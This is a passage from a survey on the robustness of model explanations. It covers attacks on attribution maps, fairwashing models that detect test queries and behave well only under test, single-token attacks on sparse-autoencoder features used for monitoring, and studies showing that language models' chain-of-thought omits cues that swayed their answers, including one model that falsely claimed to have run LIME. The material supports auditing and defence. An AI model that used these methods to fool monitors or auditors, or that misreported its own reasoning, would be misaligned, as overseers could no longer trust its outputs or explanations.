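Top-k overlap is the share of the k largest contributions, ignoring sign, that stay among the k largest. The top two were postcode and income and are now income and debt, so the overlap is 1/2. With k = 1 it would be 0, and with k = 3 it would be 1. Rank correlation uses the whole order. If d is the number of places that each of n features moves, it equals

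$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(2^2+1^2+1^2+0^2)}{4\times 15}=0.4$$

The distance between the two attributions is 0.235. If the two files are 0.01 apart after rescaling, the local Lipschitz estimate is at least 23.5.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach a goal the evaluator has set in advance. This attempt would succeed if the goal were to push the postcode out of the top two, but fail if it were the top three. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same k and the same goal. The kind of alteration also matters. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports Pawlicki's finding that shuffling values affected SHAP's stability more than adding random noise or inserting medians did.

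All the maxima are hard to find. Yeh and colleagues sample nearby inputs at random, so they may miss a far worse case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search more cleverly, with 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. Even with fewer evaluations, LIME and SHAP came out less stable than the gradient-based methods. Some of that instability may be randomness, because LIME can explain the same input differently each time. If two explanations differ by 0.1 by chance alone and their inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 100.

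### How an explanation can move while the output stands still

The function f(x) = |x| has the same output, 0.01, at x = 0.01 and x = −0.01. But its gradient, the slope that many explanation methods use, is +1 at the first point and −1 at the second. The gradient correctly indicates that a small increase in x raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second.

The measures give very different values for this flip. The explanation changes by 2 and the points are 0.02 apart, so the local Lipschitz ratio is 100. At ±0.001 the ratio would be 1,000, and it has no upper limit as the points approach zero. Max-sensitivity stays at 2. Relative stability based on the output is very large, because the output has not changed and only ε_min remains in the denominator. The version based on internal representations should be lower, because a network can compute |x| with one unit active for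 positive inputs and another for negative inputs, so its internal state changes completely between the two points. But the formula as printed divides by each unit's original value, which is zero for an inactive unit.

Many neural networks consist of a huge number of flat pieces joined at kinks like the one in |x|. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, extended the argument to such networks. All inputs with the same output form a surface, much like a contour line on a map, and the gradient points straight across it, uphill. Where the contour bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the uphill direction a long way while the height stays the same. For a gradient rescaled to length 1, in a network whose kinks have been rounded off, they proved that

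$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x')$$

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface near x, and d is the distance between the inputs along the surface. Two images can be very close in a straight line and still far apart along a winding surface, so their explanations can differ greatly. At an unrounded kink the curvature is infinite and the bound gives no protection.

### The founding attacks

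Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked explanations of 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They changed each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice, and kept the predicted class the same. In one photograph of a truck, the attack moved the explanation's highlighting to a cloud above the truck. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT were all vulnerable, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack.

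Even with random noise of this size, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. Chance alone would give about 2 per cent, since each image has roughly 50,000 pixels. The overlap figure overstates the visible change, because highlighting that moves by a few pixels lowers the overlap while a reader still sees the same region. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. An attack designed to move the map's center produced the most visible change.

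They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training images that affected it most. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential images on average stayed in the top five after the attack, and the rankings before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Slightly stronger random noise left the rank correlation at 0.8, so an evaluator who tested only with noise would have judged these explanations fairly stable.

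Ghorbani and colleagues give two reasons why such attacks succeed. First, tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up, which would explain why small images proved more robust than large ones. Second, in a deep network, the direction that changes the explanation most can differ from the direction that changes the prediction most, so an attacker can change the explanation without changing the prediction much.

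Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made explanations match a target of their choice. In one example the heat map became a picture of a sentence announcing that the explanation had been manipulated. Their program adjusts the image x′ step by step to reduce

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi^{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the network's output g close to the original, and γ sets the balance between them. The attack was tested on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. No image changed class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Attacks on gradient maps worked about as well on three other network designs.

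### Results on newer models

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP's heat maps show how closely each patch of an image matches a word. For a picture of a bench, the attack shifted the highlighting to the surroundings, but CLIP still identified the bench. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, no probability changed by more than 0.004 on average.

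They report overlap as a share of all patches that were in the top k before or after the attack. This gives lower numbers than the overlap defined above, so the table converts their figures, assuming the same number of top patches before and after.

| Dataset | Overlap as reported | Share of top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
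| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

Most of the highlighted patches stayed highlighted even on ImageNet, and nearly all did on Flickr30k. The attack's average effect is therefore milder than the bench example suggests. Altered images made for one version of CLIP also affected another, though less strongly, so an attacker may not need access to the exact model in use.

A model's predictions can be robust even when its explanations are not. *eXIAA* (2025) reports an attack that uses images from the class the model ranked second. The attack changed the models' gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP-based explanations more than it changed their predictions.

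*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations of what happens inside language models. A sparse autoencoder translates a model's internal activity into a few active features from a dictionary of many thousands, which researchers then label with concepts. Someone monitoring a model could watch for features linked to harmful requests. Li and colleagues changed a single token (a word or part of a word) in texts given to Gemma 2 and Llama 3. They tried to change the set of active features, make it resemble the set for an unrelated text, or switch one chosen feature on or off. They scored the first two goals by top-k overlap and the last by attack success rate. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated text.

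Most of these attacks worked, and Li and colleagues conclude that the features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing. Their method assumes that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, which is doubtful because adding "not" changes one token and reverses a sentence. Some of their texts had only five to ten tokens. The better evidence is that the features changed more than the language model's own activity, which they are supposed to describe and which barely changed, so the fault lies largely with the autoencoder. CLIP, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 all date from 2024 or earlier, and their weights are public. These attacks use a model's gradients, which outsiders cannot obtain directly from the leading closed models.

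### Defences when computing the explanation

The simplest defence is to average the gradients over noisy copies of the input, typically 10 to 50, as SmoothGrad does. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, which needs less computation because it takes only one pass through the network. It smooths the network's kinks when computing the explanation, without changing the predictions. When they attacked the smoothed explanations directly, the results resembled the attacker's target much less than they did without smoothing.

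Smoothing the function |x| makes the explanation stable near x = 0 but almost erases a real effect there. With β = 1, a typical setting, the smoothed slope is +0.005 at x = 0.01 and −0.005 at x = −0.01, while the true slopes are +1 and −1. Far from the kink, the distortion is small. At x = 5, the smoothed slope is 0.99.

Smoothing can still improve faithfulness, depending on the measure. Yeh and colleagues use infidelity, the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict how the output will respond to changes in the input. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the max-sensitivity of gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59 but infidelity hardly changed (0.25 to 0.24), and on the small images of CIFAR-10, sensitivity stayed at 1.15. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that stability and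 faithfulness can rise together because smoothing trades some accuracy at one point for better average accuracy over the surrounding area.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast a SmoothGrad explanation can change as the input changes. The limit is proportional to the model's steepest slope and inversely proportional to the amount of noise added to the input. However, with more noise, the explanation describes a wider area around the input and is less specific to that input.

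Another defence averages the maps of several explanation methods. Baniecki and Biecek report that this works because the attacker has targeted only one of them. The defence is not guaranteed to work, because an attacker who knows which methods are in the average can target the average itself, and attacks on one gradient-based method sometimes work on others. The evaluator also has to run every method, and the average no longer measures what any single method measures.

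Only a certificate rules out every attack within a stated limit. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats a heat map as a label for each pixel, such as important or unimportant. It adds noise to the image many times and gives each pixel its most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least p_A, and the runner-up has at most p_B, the standard result for this technique is that no change smaller than R can alter the label:

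$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr]$$

Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32 for an image with values between 0 and 1. An attacker who may change every value in a 224-by-224 color image by 8 levels out of 255 can move the image by 12.2, which is 38 times R. A certificate of that size would not cover the attacks of 2017. The certificate also applies to the smoothed map, not the original, and a certified label can still be wrong.

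*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines "stability" differently, as whether the prediction stays the same when features are added to those the explanation selected. Soft stability is the probability that it stays the same after up to r additions, and hard stability requires that it always does. LIME and SHAP explanations that look alike can have very different soft stability. These measures test whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction, but they don't protect against someone who alters the input.

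Developers can also train a model so that its explanations change less, but that alters the model as well as the explanation.

### Must a good explanation be stable?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation that is valid around an input must stay roughly constant there, because a reader who wants to apply it to similar cases needs it to hold for them. For example, an applicant who is told that 5,000 more income would bring approval may apply again months later with slightly different debts. The advice is no use to them if that small difference changes it.

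Stability does not guarantee a good explanation, since the most stable explanation is a constant, as Yeh and colleagues point out. A good explanation need not always be stable either. Suppose the bank's model refuses people from certain districts if they earn less than 35,000, and refuses people with debts over 10,000 if they earn 35,000 or more. An applicant from one of those districts has debts of 12,000. The model refuses this person at an income of 34,990 because of the district and at 35,010 because of the debt. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should vary where the model's behavior does. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own attacks similarly, arguing that the gradient map correctly describes the network at both images and that the fragility is in the network, not the map.

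Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that the answer depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for faults needs to see the switch from postcode to debt. Someone who wants to know what generally predicts repayment may prefer an explanation limited to factors that matter throughout the neighbourhood, even if that makes the explanation more stable than the model. A smoothed mixture of the two reasons would be the worst choice for the applicant, because it would hide the threshold. The bank should give the reason that applies at the applicant's income and add that the reason changes at 35,000.

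Poor stability is therefore a sign that an explanation holds only for a narrow range of inputs. An evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether the explanation method or the model is responsible, and so which one to improve. Comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did, helps to separate the two causes.

Stability is weak evidence that an explanation is useful. Yeh and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on a caption beside it, and asked 16 people to tell them apart using explanations. People were right 47 per cent of the time with plain gradients and 50 per cent with smoothed ones, no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were right 88 per cent of the time with an explanation built to minimize infidelity, though its designers had fitted it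 to this choice between the two halves of the image.

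## Models built to produce misleading explanations

Fairwashing is the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. The model's owner does this to mislead an auditor, a regulator or a person affected by the model's decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the term in *Fairwashing* (2019), out of concern that laws requiring explanations do not specify what a valid one is. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish attacks that change the model from attacks that leave it unchanged and substitute a different explanation, which can mislead users into trusting the model.

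An explanation can also mislead by honest error. In an earlier example, a surrogate showed a gap of 8 percentage points between two groups' approval rates when the real gap was 20. This would be an honest error if the bank had fitted one surrogate in the usual way and published it, but fairwashing if it had fitted fifty and published the one with the smallest gap.

The same distinction applies to incomplete explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favors one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have received the loan if they belonged to that group, or if they earned twice as much. Giving only the income explanation is incomplete if the bank's software happens to return it first, but it is fairwashing if the bank picks it to hide the other one. Either way, the applicant reads the same explanation and loses the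 same grounds for contesting the decision. To prove fairwashing, an auditor would need to know which explanations the bank considered and rejected.

### A model that behaves well only under test

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use to probe a model are unrealistic, such as an applicant with an income of 4,000 and debts of 300,000. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model can detect such inputs and treat them differently. They combined a biased model f with a harmless model ψ:

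$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Slack and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to tell real cases from altered ones, using examples of each. Real people receive the biased decisions of f, while LIME and SHAP mostly record the behavior of ψ.

The three datasets covered 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model used only the protected attribute, which made it as biased as possible. The harmless model used one or two features unrelated to that attribute or, for the loan data, the size of the repayments relative to income.

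The measure of success is the rank of the protected attribute in the explanation. Before the attack, LIME and SHAP correctly ranked it first. The table shows how often they no longer did so after the attack, and how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as f on real cases.

| Dataset and protected attribute | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Same decision as f (SHAP attack) |
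|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities, share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit, sex | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

According to the paper's introduction, the explanations did not flag the protected attribute as important for any test case, but in these results SHAP still ranked race first for a third of defendants when ψ used two features. SHAP is harder to fool because its attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads the credit over several features, including race.

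To fool SHAP, the owner also had to give up some of the discrimination. For the communities, ψ's decisions were essentially coin tosses, which would match f's about half the time. An overall match of 75 per cent therefore suggests that the detector mistook about half of the real communities for test inputs, so they got the unbiased decision. The attack on LIME matched f in every case, so it kept all of the discrimination.

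The attack's success depends on how accurately the detector identifies altered inputs. Slack and colleagues measured this accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of altered inputs the detector catches with the share of flagged inputs that were actually altered. LIME failed abruptly once the score reached about 0.8, while SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually. Changing the settings of LIME or SHAP made little difference. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

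A real lender's model would use many features, and the protected attribute or its proxies would contribute only part of the score. The experiments prove that the attack is possible, but not how well it would hide this more ordinary bias.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with most of the original code and got nearly identical results. They then tested a defence that multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The defence's accuracy, apparently the share of defendants for whom race still ranked first, stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's.

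Multiplication is an odd choice for this purpose. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, the attack changed the LIME value for race from −0.42 to 0.0. Multiplying by that zero would hide race in the combined score even if SHAP had correctly identified it. Multiplying two negative values would also give a positive score. SHAP values can be negative, like the −0.07 for years in the job in the bank example, although Chauhan and colleagues state that they lie between 0 and 1.

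They preferred multiplying the LIME and SHAP explanations to averaging them because an average loses information when the two disagree strongly. But strong disagreement may indicate manipulation, so an auditor would do better to compare the two explanations side by side.

More seriously, Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that every attack in the experiment targeted LIME or SHAP alone. An owner could target the combined method, as an attacker can with averaged heat maps. The researchers also have not yet tested how well the combined method explains ordinary models.

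### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

An owner can leave the model alone and look for a flattering surrogate. The program that Aïvodji and colleagues wrote in 2019, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{error}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

Error is the share of cases in which the rules disagree with the model, unfairness is the difference between the groups' rates of positive outcomes, and K is the number of rules. A higher β gives more weight to looking fair, and a higher λ favors shorter lists. Aïvodji and colleagues kept the resulting lists that were at most half as unfair as the model and chose the one with the highest fidelity. A separate auditing tool then ranked the features by importance.

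| Dataset | Unfairness, model | Unfairness, surrogate | Fidelity | Rank of protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 | 2nd → last |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 | 5th → 13th |

Explaining a single decision is even easier, because the rules only have to reproduce one output. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women in the Adult dataset whom the model had classified as low earners. For each woman, LaundryML found rules that gave the same classification and showed no gap between men and women among similar cases.

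An auditor might respond by requiring high fidelity, but simple arithmetic limits how much this helps. Changing one person's outcome moves the approval rate of a small group more than that of a large one. To hide a gap of g, a surrogate therefore needs to disagree with the model in only a share g × p of all cases, where p is the smaller group's share of the population:

$$\text{highest possible fidelity}=1-g\,p$$

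If the two groups are equally large, a surrogate that hides a 20-point gap can reach at most 90 per cent fidelity. If the smaller group makes up 10 per cent of applicants, the limit is 98 per cent. A 95 per cent fidelity requirement would block the first surrogate but not the second, so it protects small minorities least. Real surrogates fall short of these limits because they are simple and cannot openly use the protected attribute.

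*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the experiments to four datasets, several kinds of model and four definitions of unfairness. Logistic regressions that were at most half as unfair as the model they explained still had fidelity above 92 per cent on Adult, 96 per cent on a bank's marketing data, 81 per cent on COMPAS and 90 per cent on credit-card defaults.

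Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. The credit-card models had gaps of only 1 to 4 points, so there was little to hide. In Adult, about three quarters of people earn less than $50,000, so a rule that predicted low income for everyone would match most of the model's outputs and show no gap. The COMPAS models had the largest gaps and were the hardest to disguise.

### Catching a fairwashed surrogate

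An auditor could test a suspicious surrogate on people the owner did not use when choosing it. In the 2021 experiments this seldom helped, because fidelity and unfairness were similar for the new people. Updating the model did not reliably expose the surrogate either. On the Adult dataset, one surrogate had 95 per cent fidelity to the neural network it was built for and 93 to 95 per cent fidelity to three other models.

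Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that drops in fidelity would expose only a fraction of fairwashed explanations, but they don't give a detection rate, the share that a test catches. A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lenders fairwash, and a test catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of honest lenders. It would flag 16 lenders that fairwash and 98 that don't. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest training a classifier on pairs of honest and fairwashed explanations. AXE, a newer measure of explanation quality discussed in a later section, offers another approach.

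They also propose measuring how much room a model's owner has to understate its unfairness. An auditor finds the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates that meet a required fidelity. If the range extends far below the model's own unfairness, fairwashing is easy. The range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, which fits the other results. However, an honest owner's model may also have a wide range, so the range shows only the opportunity for fairwashing.

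### The same decisions with a different explanation

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, changed the model's explanations while keeping its decisions the same. In their example, a bank scores applicants by adding 0.9 times sex (1 for men, −1 for women) to 0.1 times income. The bank then adds tax paid as a third feature. Tax is always 40 per cent of income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity without changing any score:

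$$0.9\,\text{sex}+0.1\,\text{income}+1000\,(0.4\,\text{income}-\text{tax})=0.9\,\text{sex}+400.1\,\text{income}-1000\,\text{tax}$$

An explanation based on these weights presents income and tax as the main reasons and makes sex seem negligible. For an applicant with a rescaled income of 1, income contributes +400.1 and tax −400. An auditor who added these two contributions, because one feature determines the other, would get 0.1 and see that sex matters more.

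The general theorem applies to data that vary in only d of the D possible directions, such as photographs, which occupy a thin slice of all possible arrangements of pixels. For any model with limited slopes, another model exists that gives the same output for every real case, but whose explanation matches a target the owner chooses with a mean squared error of at most d/D. This works because training determines the model's slopes only along the d directions, so the owner can set the others freely. The proof covers gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through a network.

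Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers until their explanations resembled the number 42. Similarity to the target was around 0.8, where 1 is identical, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 percentage points. A single retrained network produced misleading explanations under gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients.

The theorem in this paper concerns particular explanation methods. That is much narrower than the claim Popoola and Sheppard cite it to prove, that no axiomatic post-hoc method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. Anders and colleagues also propose discarding the part of the explanation that points away from the real data, and the theorem does not apply to explanations modified in this way. In theory, the original and the manipulated model then have identical explanations. In practice, the modified explanations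 were considerably harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted them directly. However, they require a lot of computation. For a dataset of small photographs, estimating the directions of the real data took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

### Reassigning outputs among people

*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes an attack, TIRA (targeted identity re-association), that keeps a model's scores but changes which person each score belongs to. It ranks people by score and repeatedly swaps people from different groups who are close together in the ranking. An evaluator can judge such an attack by comparing the change in fairness scores with the change in the SHAP value of the protected attribute, which was sex in both of the paper's datasets.

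These are the fairness scores for one version of the attack with the same settings on both datasets. Zero is ideal.

| Difference between groups | Diabetes, before | Diabetes, after | German Credit, before | German Credit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 0.47 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Equal opportunity (correctly predicted positives) | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Equal odds (error rates) | 0.03 | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

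The attack made two of the three fairness scores worse on both the diabetes data and German Credit, although Khan and Khan write that it consistently moved the scores towards their ideal values. The score for positive predictions improved on the diabetes data but got worse on German Credit. The procedure may explain this difference, because every swap moves the same group down the ranking. That group started with more positive predictions in the diabetes data, so the gap closed, but it started with fewer in German Credit, so the gap grew.

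There is less evidence about SHAP. One chart, for one model and about 100 diabetes patients, shows SHAP giving the protected attribute an attribution of effectively zero after the attack. Khan and Khan note that Yuan and Dasgupta had proved that exact Shapley values cannot detect this kind of shuffling, but had found that practical SHAP software sometimes can.

Whether TIRA hides unfairness depends on whether the swapped scores are used to make decisions. If they are, the gap in positive predictions really closes, though some people get someone else's score. If only the auditor receives them, the owner has falsified the records, and the auditor could find out by asking a sample of people what decision they got.

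### The argument against certifying fairness from query answers

Popoola and Sheppard's conclusion that post-hoc methods cannot certify fair reasoning rests on this proof sketch:

1. An auditor without access to a model's workings sees only its answers to queries, and computes explanations from those answers.
2. For any unfair model, an owner can build another that makes the same decisions about real people but answers the auditor's queries exactly as a fair model would.
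3. The auditor then gets identical explanations for the disguised model and the fair one.
4. A certificate based on those explanations must therefore approve both or neither.

Steps 3 and 4 follow if step 2 is true, but step 2 assumes that the auditor's queries differ from real cases. If the auditor submits a real applicant's file, the disguised model has to give its real, unfair decision. In experiments by Slack and colleagues, LIME and SHAP ranked race first again when the detector could not separate altered inputs from real ones. The proof sketch therefore covers only auditors who rely on recognizable queries, while its conclusion is broader.

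A different argument supports part of the conclusion even when the auditor uses real files. In the loan example, the auditor cannot tell from real applicants' files whether the model uses income or tax, because the two always move together. If some feature tracked sex just as closely, the auditor could not tell from real files which of the two the model used. The auditor would need a file in which the two did not move together, and the owner's model might detect such a file because it is unrealistic.

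But if two models make the same decision about every real applicant, they have the same approval rates for men and women. The auditor may not be able to tell whether the model uses sex or its stand-in, which matters where the law forbids using sex at all. The auditor can still measure how often the model refuses women. With 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from each group, the margin of error for the difference in approval rates is about 4 percentage points, so the auditor can establish a 20-point gap whatever explanation the bank provides.

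### What an auditor can do instead

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a model's owner seldom needs a trick to get a convenient explanation, because many explanations of one decision are defensible. They found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German Credit dataset. On a set of diabetes records, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on about 94 per cent of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where they agreed. An owner can pick whichever model, explanation method or comparison data gives the most convenient result. An auditor can rule out unreasonable choices but has no correct explanation to compare the rest with.

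Bordt and colleagues distinguish this adversarial setting from cooperative ones, such as a developer looking for faults, where nobody gains from a misleading explanation. In the adversarial setting, they advise an auditor who can query the model to ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions directly, on data the auditor chooses. They call explanations useless once an auditor has query access. This is convincing for explanations the owner supplies, but an auditor who has found a gap may still want to run an explanation method to look for its cause. Bordt and colleagues accept that some direct tests would resemble explanation methods.

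Access to the model helps against some attacks. An auditor reading the code could find the separate detector that Slack and colleagues used. But the networks that Anders and colleagues retrained contain no such part, and the gradient methods that these researchers fooled already use the model's internal workings. With the training data and code, an auditor could also retrain the model and try other explanations, but Bordt and colleagues warn that this takes considerable staff and money.

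A better defense against Slack and colleagues' attack is to use queries that the model's owner cannot recognize as an audit. An auditor could submit pairs of realistic applications through the bank's normal channels, with the two applications in each pair differing only in the protected attribute. This works only if both applications are plausible, so it cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together.

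The remaining option is to require a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them against an opponent. The loan example from Anders and colleagues is a small test of this kind, and the model fails it. Its formula has only three weights, but the large weights on income and tax obscure the effect of sex. An auditor could prevent this by forbidding features that duplicate one another. A feature such as postcode could still act as a proxy for race, but its weight would be visible.

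The auditor must also confirm that the published rules are the ones that make the decisions, because LaundryML's surrogates are readable rules too. This check is much easier than judging a surrogate, which may sometimes disagree with its model, because the rules that make the decisions should match every one. Even a surrogate with 98 per cent fidelity has a 95 per cent chance of at least one mismatch in 150 randomly chosen cases.

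## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Chatbot users usually see explanations that the model itself wrote. These may be justifications that follow the answer, or chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Suppose the bank replaces its credit model with a language model, which refuses an applicant and writes that the applicant's income is too low for the loan.

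SHAP and Integrated Gradients can mislead, but both calculate their scores from the model's outputs or gradients. By contrast, the model produced the sentence about income the way it produces all its text, by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, and nothing in that process requires the sentence to match the computation behind the refusal. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model takes its own earlier text as input, but that reasoning may still omit the deciding factor.

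*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which the AI company Anthropic traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases the model wrote plausible steps leading to an answer that a different computation had produced. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models to score the importance of input features and then describe how they had calculated the scores. ChatGPT-5 most often replied that it had run LIME, and supplied the formulas. LIME needs many separate runs on altered inputs, but ChatGPT-5 had produced its scores in a single response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME in full. Llama 3.1 8B's description changed from case to case.

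A model might still have better information about itself than an outsider. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behavior, and a separate copy to predict how they would change the other model's. In both cases, the outsider did as well as the model itself. Earlier results are mixed, but this one gives little reason to trust a model's account of itself over an outsider's based on the same evidence.

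### Adding a cue and counting admissions

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the best-known test of written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a cue favoring one answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion, to the prompt. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the cues shifted the models' answers significantly, but the written reasoning did not mention the cues.

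Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a test of this kind on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue, then again with cues pointing to a wrong option. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed and the new answer was the one the cue suggested. The score is

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

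Testing 12 models on 498 questions with each of five cues produced 29,880 answers, of which 10,276 switched to the option the cue suggested. Another language model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged its dependence on the cue in 7,161 of these cases, a disclosure rate of 69.7 per cent. The judge found no such acknowledgement in the other 3,115, although some of those texts may still have mentioned the cue. Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with model size.

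Young's second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. It found 8,485 disclosures, or 82.6 per cent.

| Cue | Influenced answers | Disclosed (single judge) | Disclosed (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
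| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models disclose social pressure less often than cues that involve breaking rules. But the professor's opinion has the second-lowest disclosure rate by one method and the highest by the other. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge counts reasoning that depends on the professor's opinion. A text that mentions the opinion but argues for the same option on other grounds can pass the keyword search and fail the judge's test.

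Some answers may also have changed by chance. If a model changes 5 per cent of its answers when asked the same questions again, and a third of those changes land on the suggested option, about 100 answers per cue would switch to that option by chance, with no influence to disclose. These would make up 3 per cent of the answers counted as influenced by the stolen answer key but 15 per cent for the supposed earlier answer, so chance could explain part of that cue's low disclosure rate. Asking each question several times without a cue would show how often answers change by chance.

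Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) had used the same six types of cue, five of which appear in the table. It found disclosure rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent, and Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of disclosure and updates to the model may account for the difference. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the cues and the judge as well as the model, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

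Many users see only the final answer, which discloses far less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which a cue had influenced one of 12 models. The cue appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and in both in the remaining 32.3 per cent. A user who saw only the answer would therefore have learned of the cue in about a third of cases. The difference could be smaller for questions that call for a full reply, because a model that has to pick one of four options may write little besides the letter.

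### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit the cue and still be accurate about everything it includes. They call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text leaves out most of what happens in a large network. In their cue tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the texts failed. They then applied other tests to the failed texts. One test replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning had contributed to it. Another makes the model unlearn one step of the reasoning and checks the answer again. For some models, more than half of the texts that had failed the cue test passed another test.

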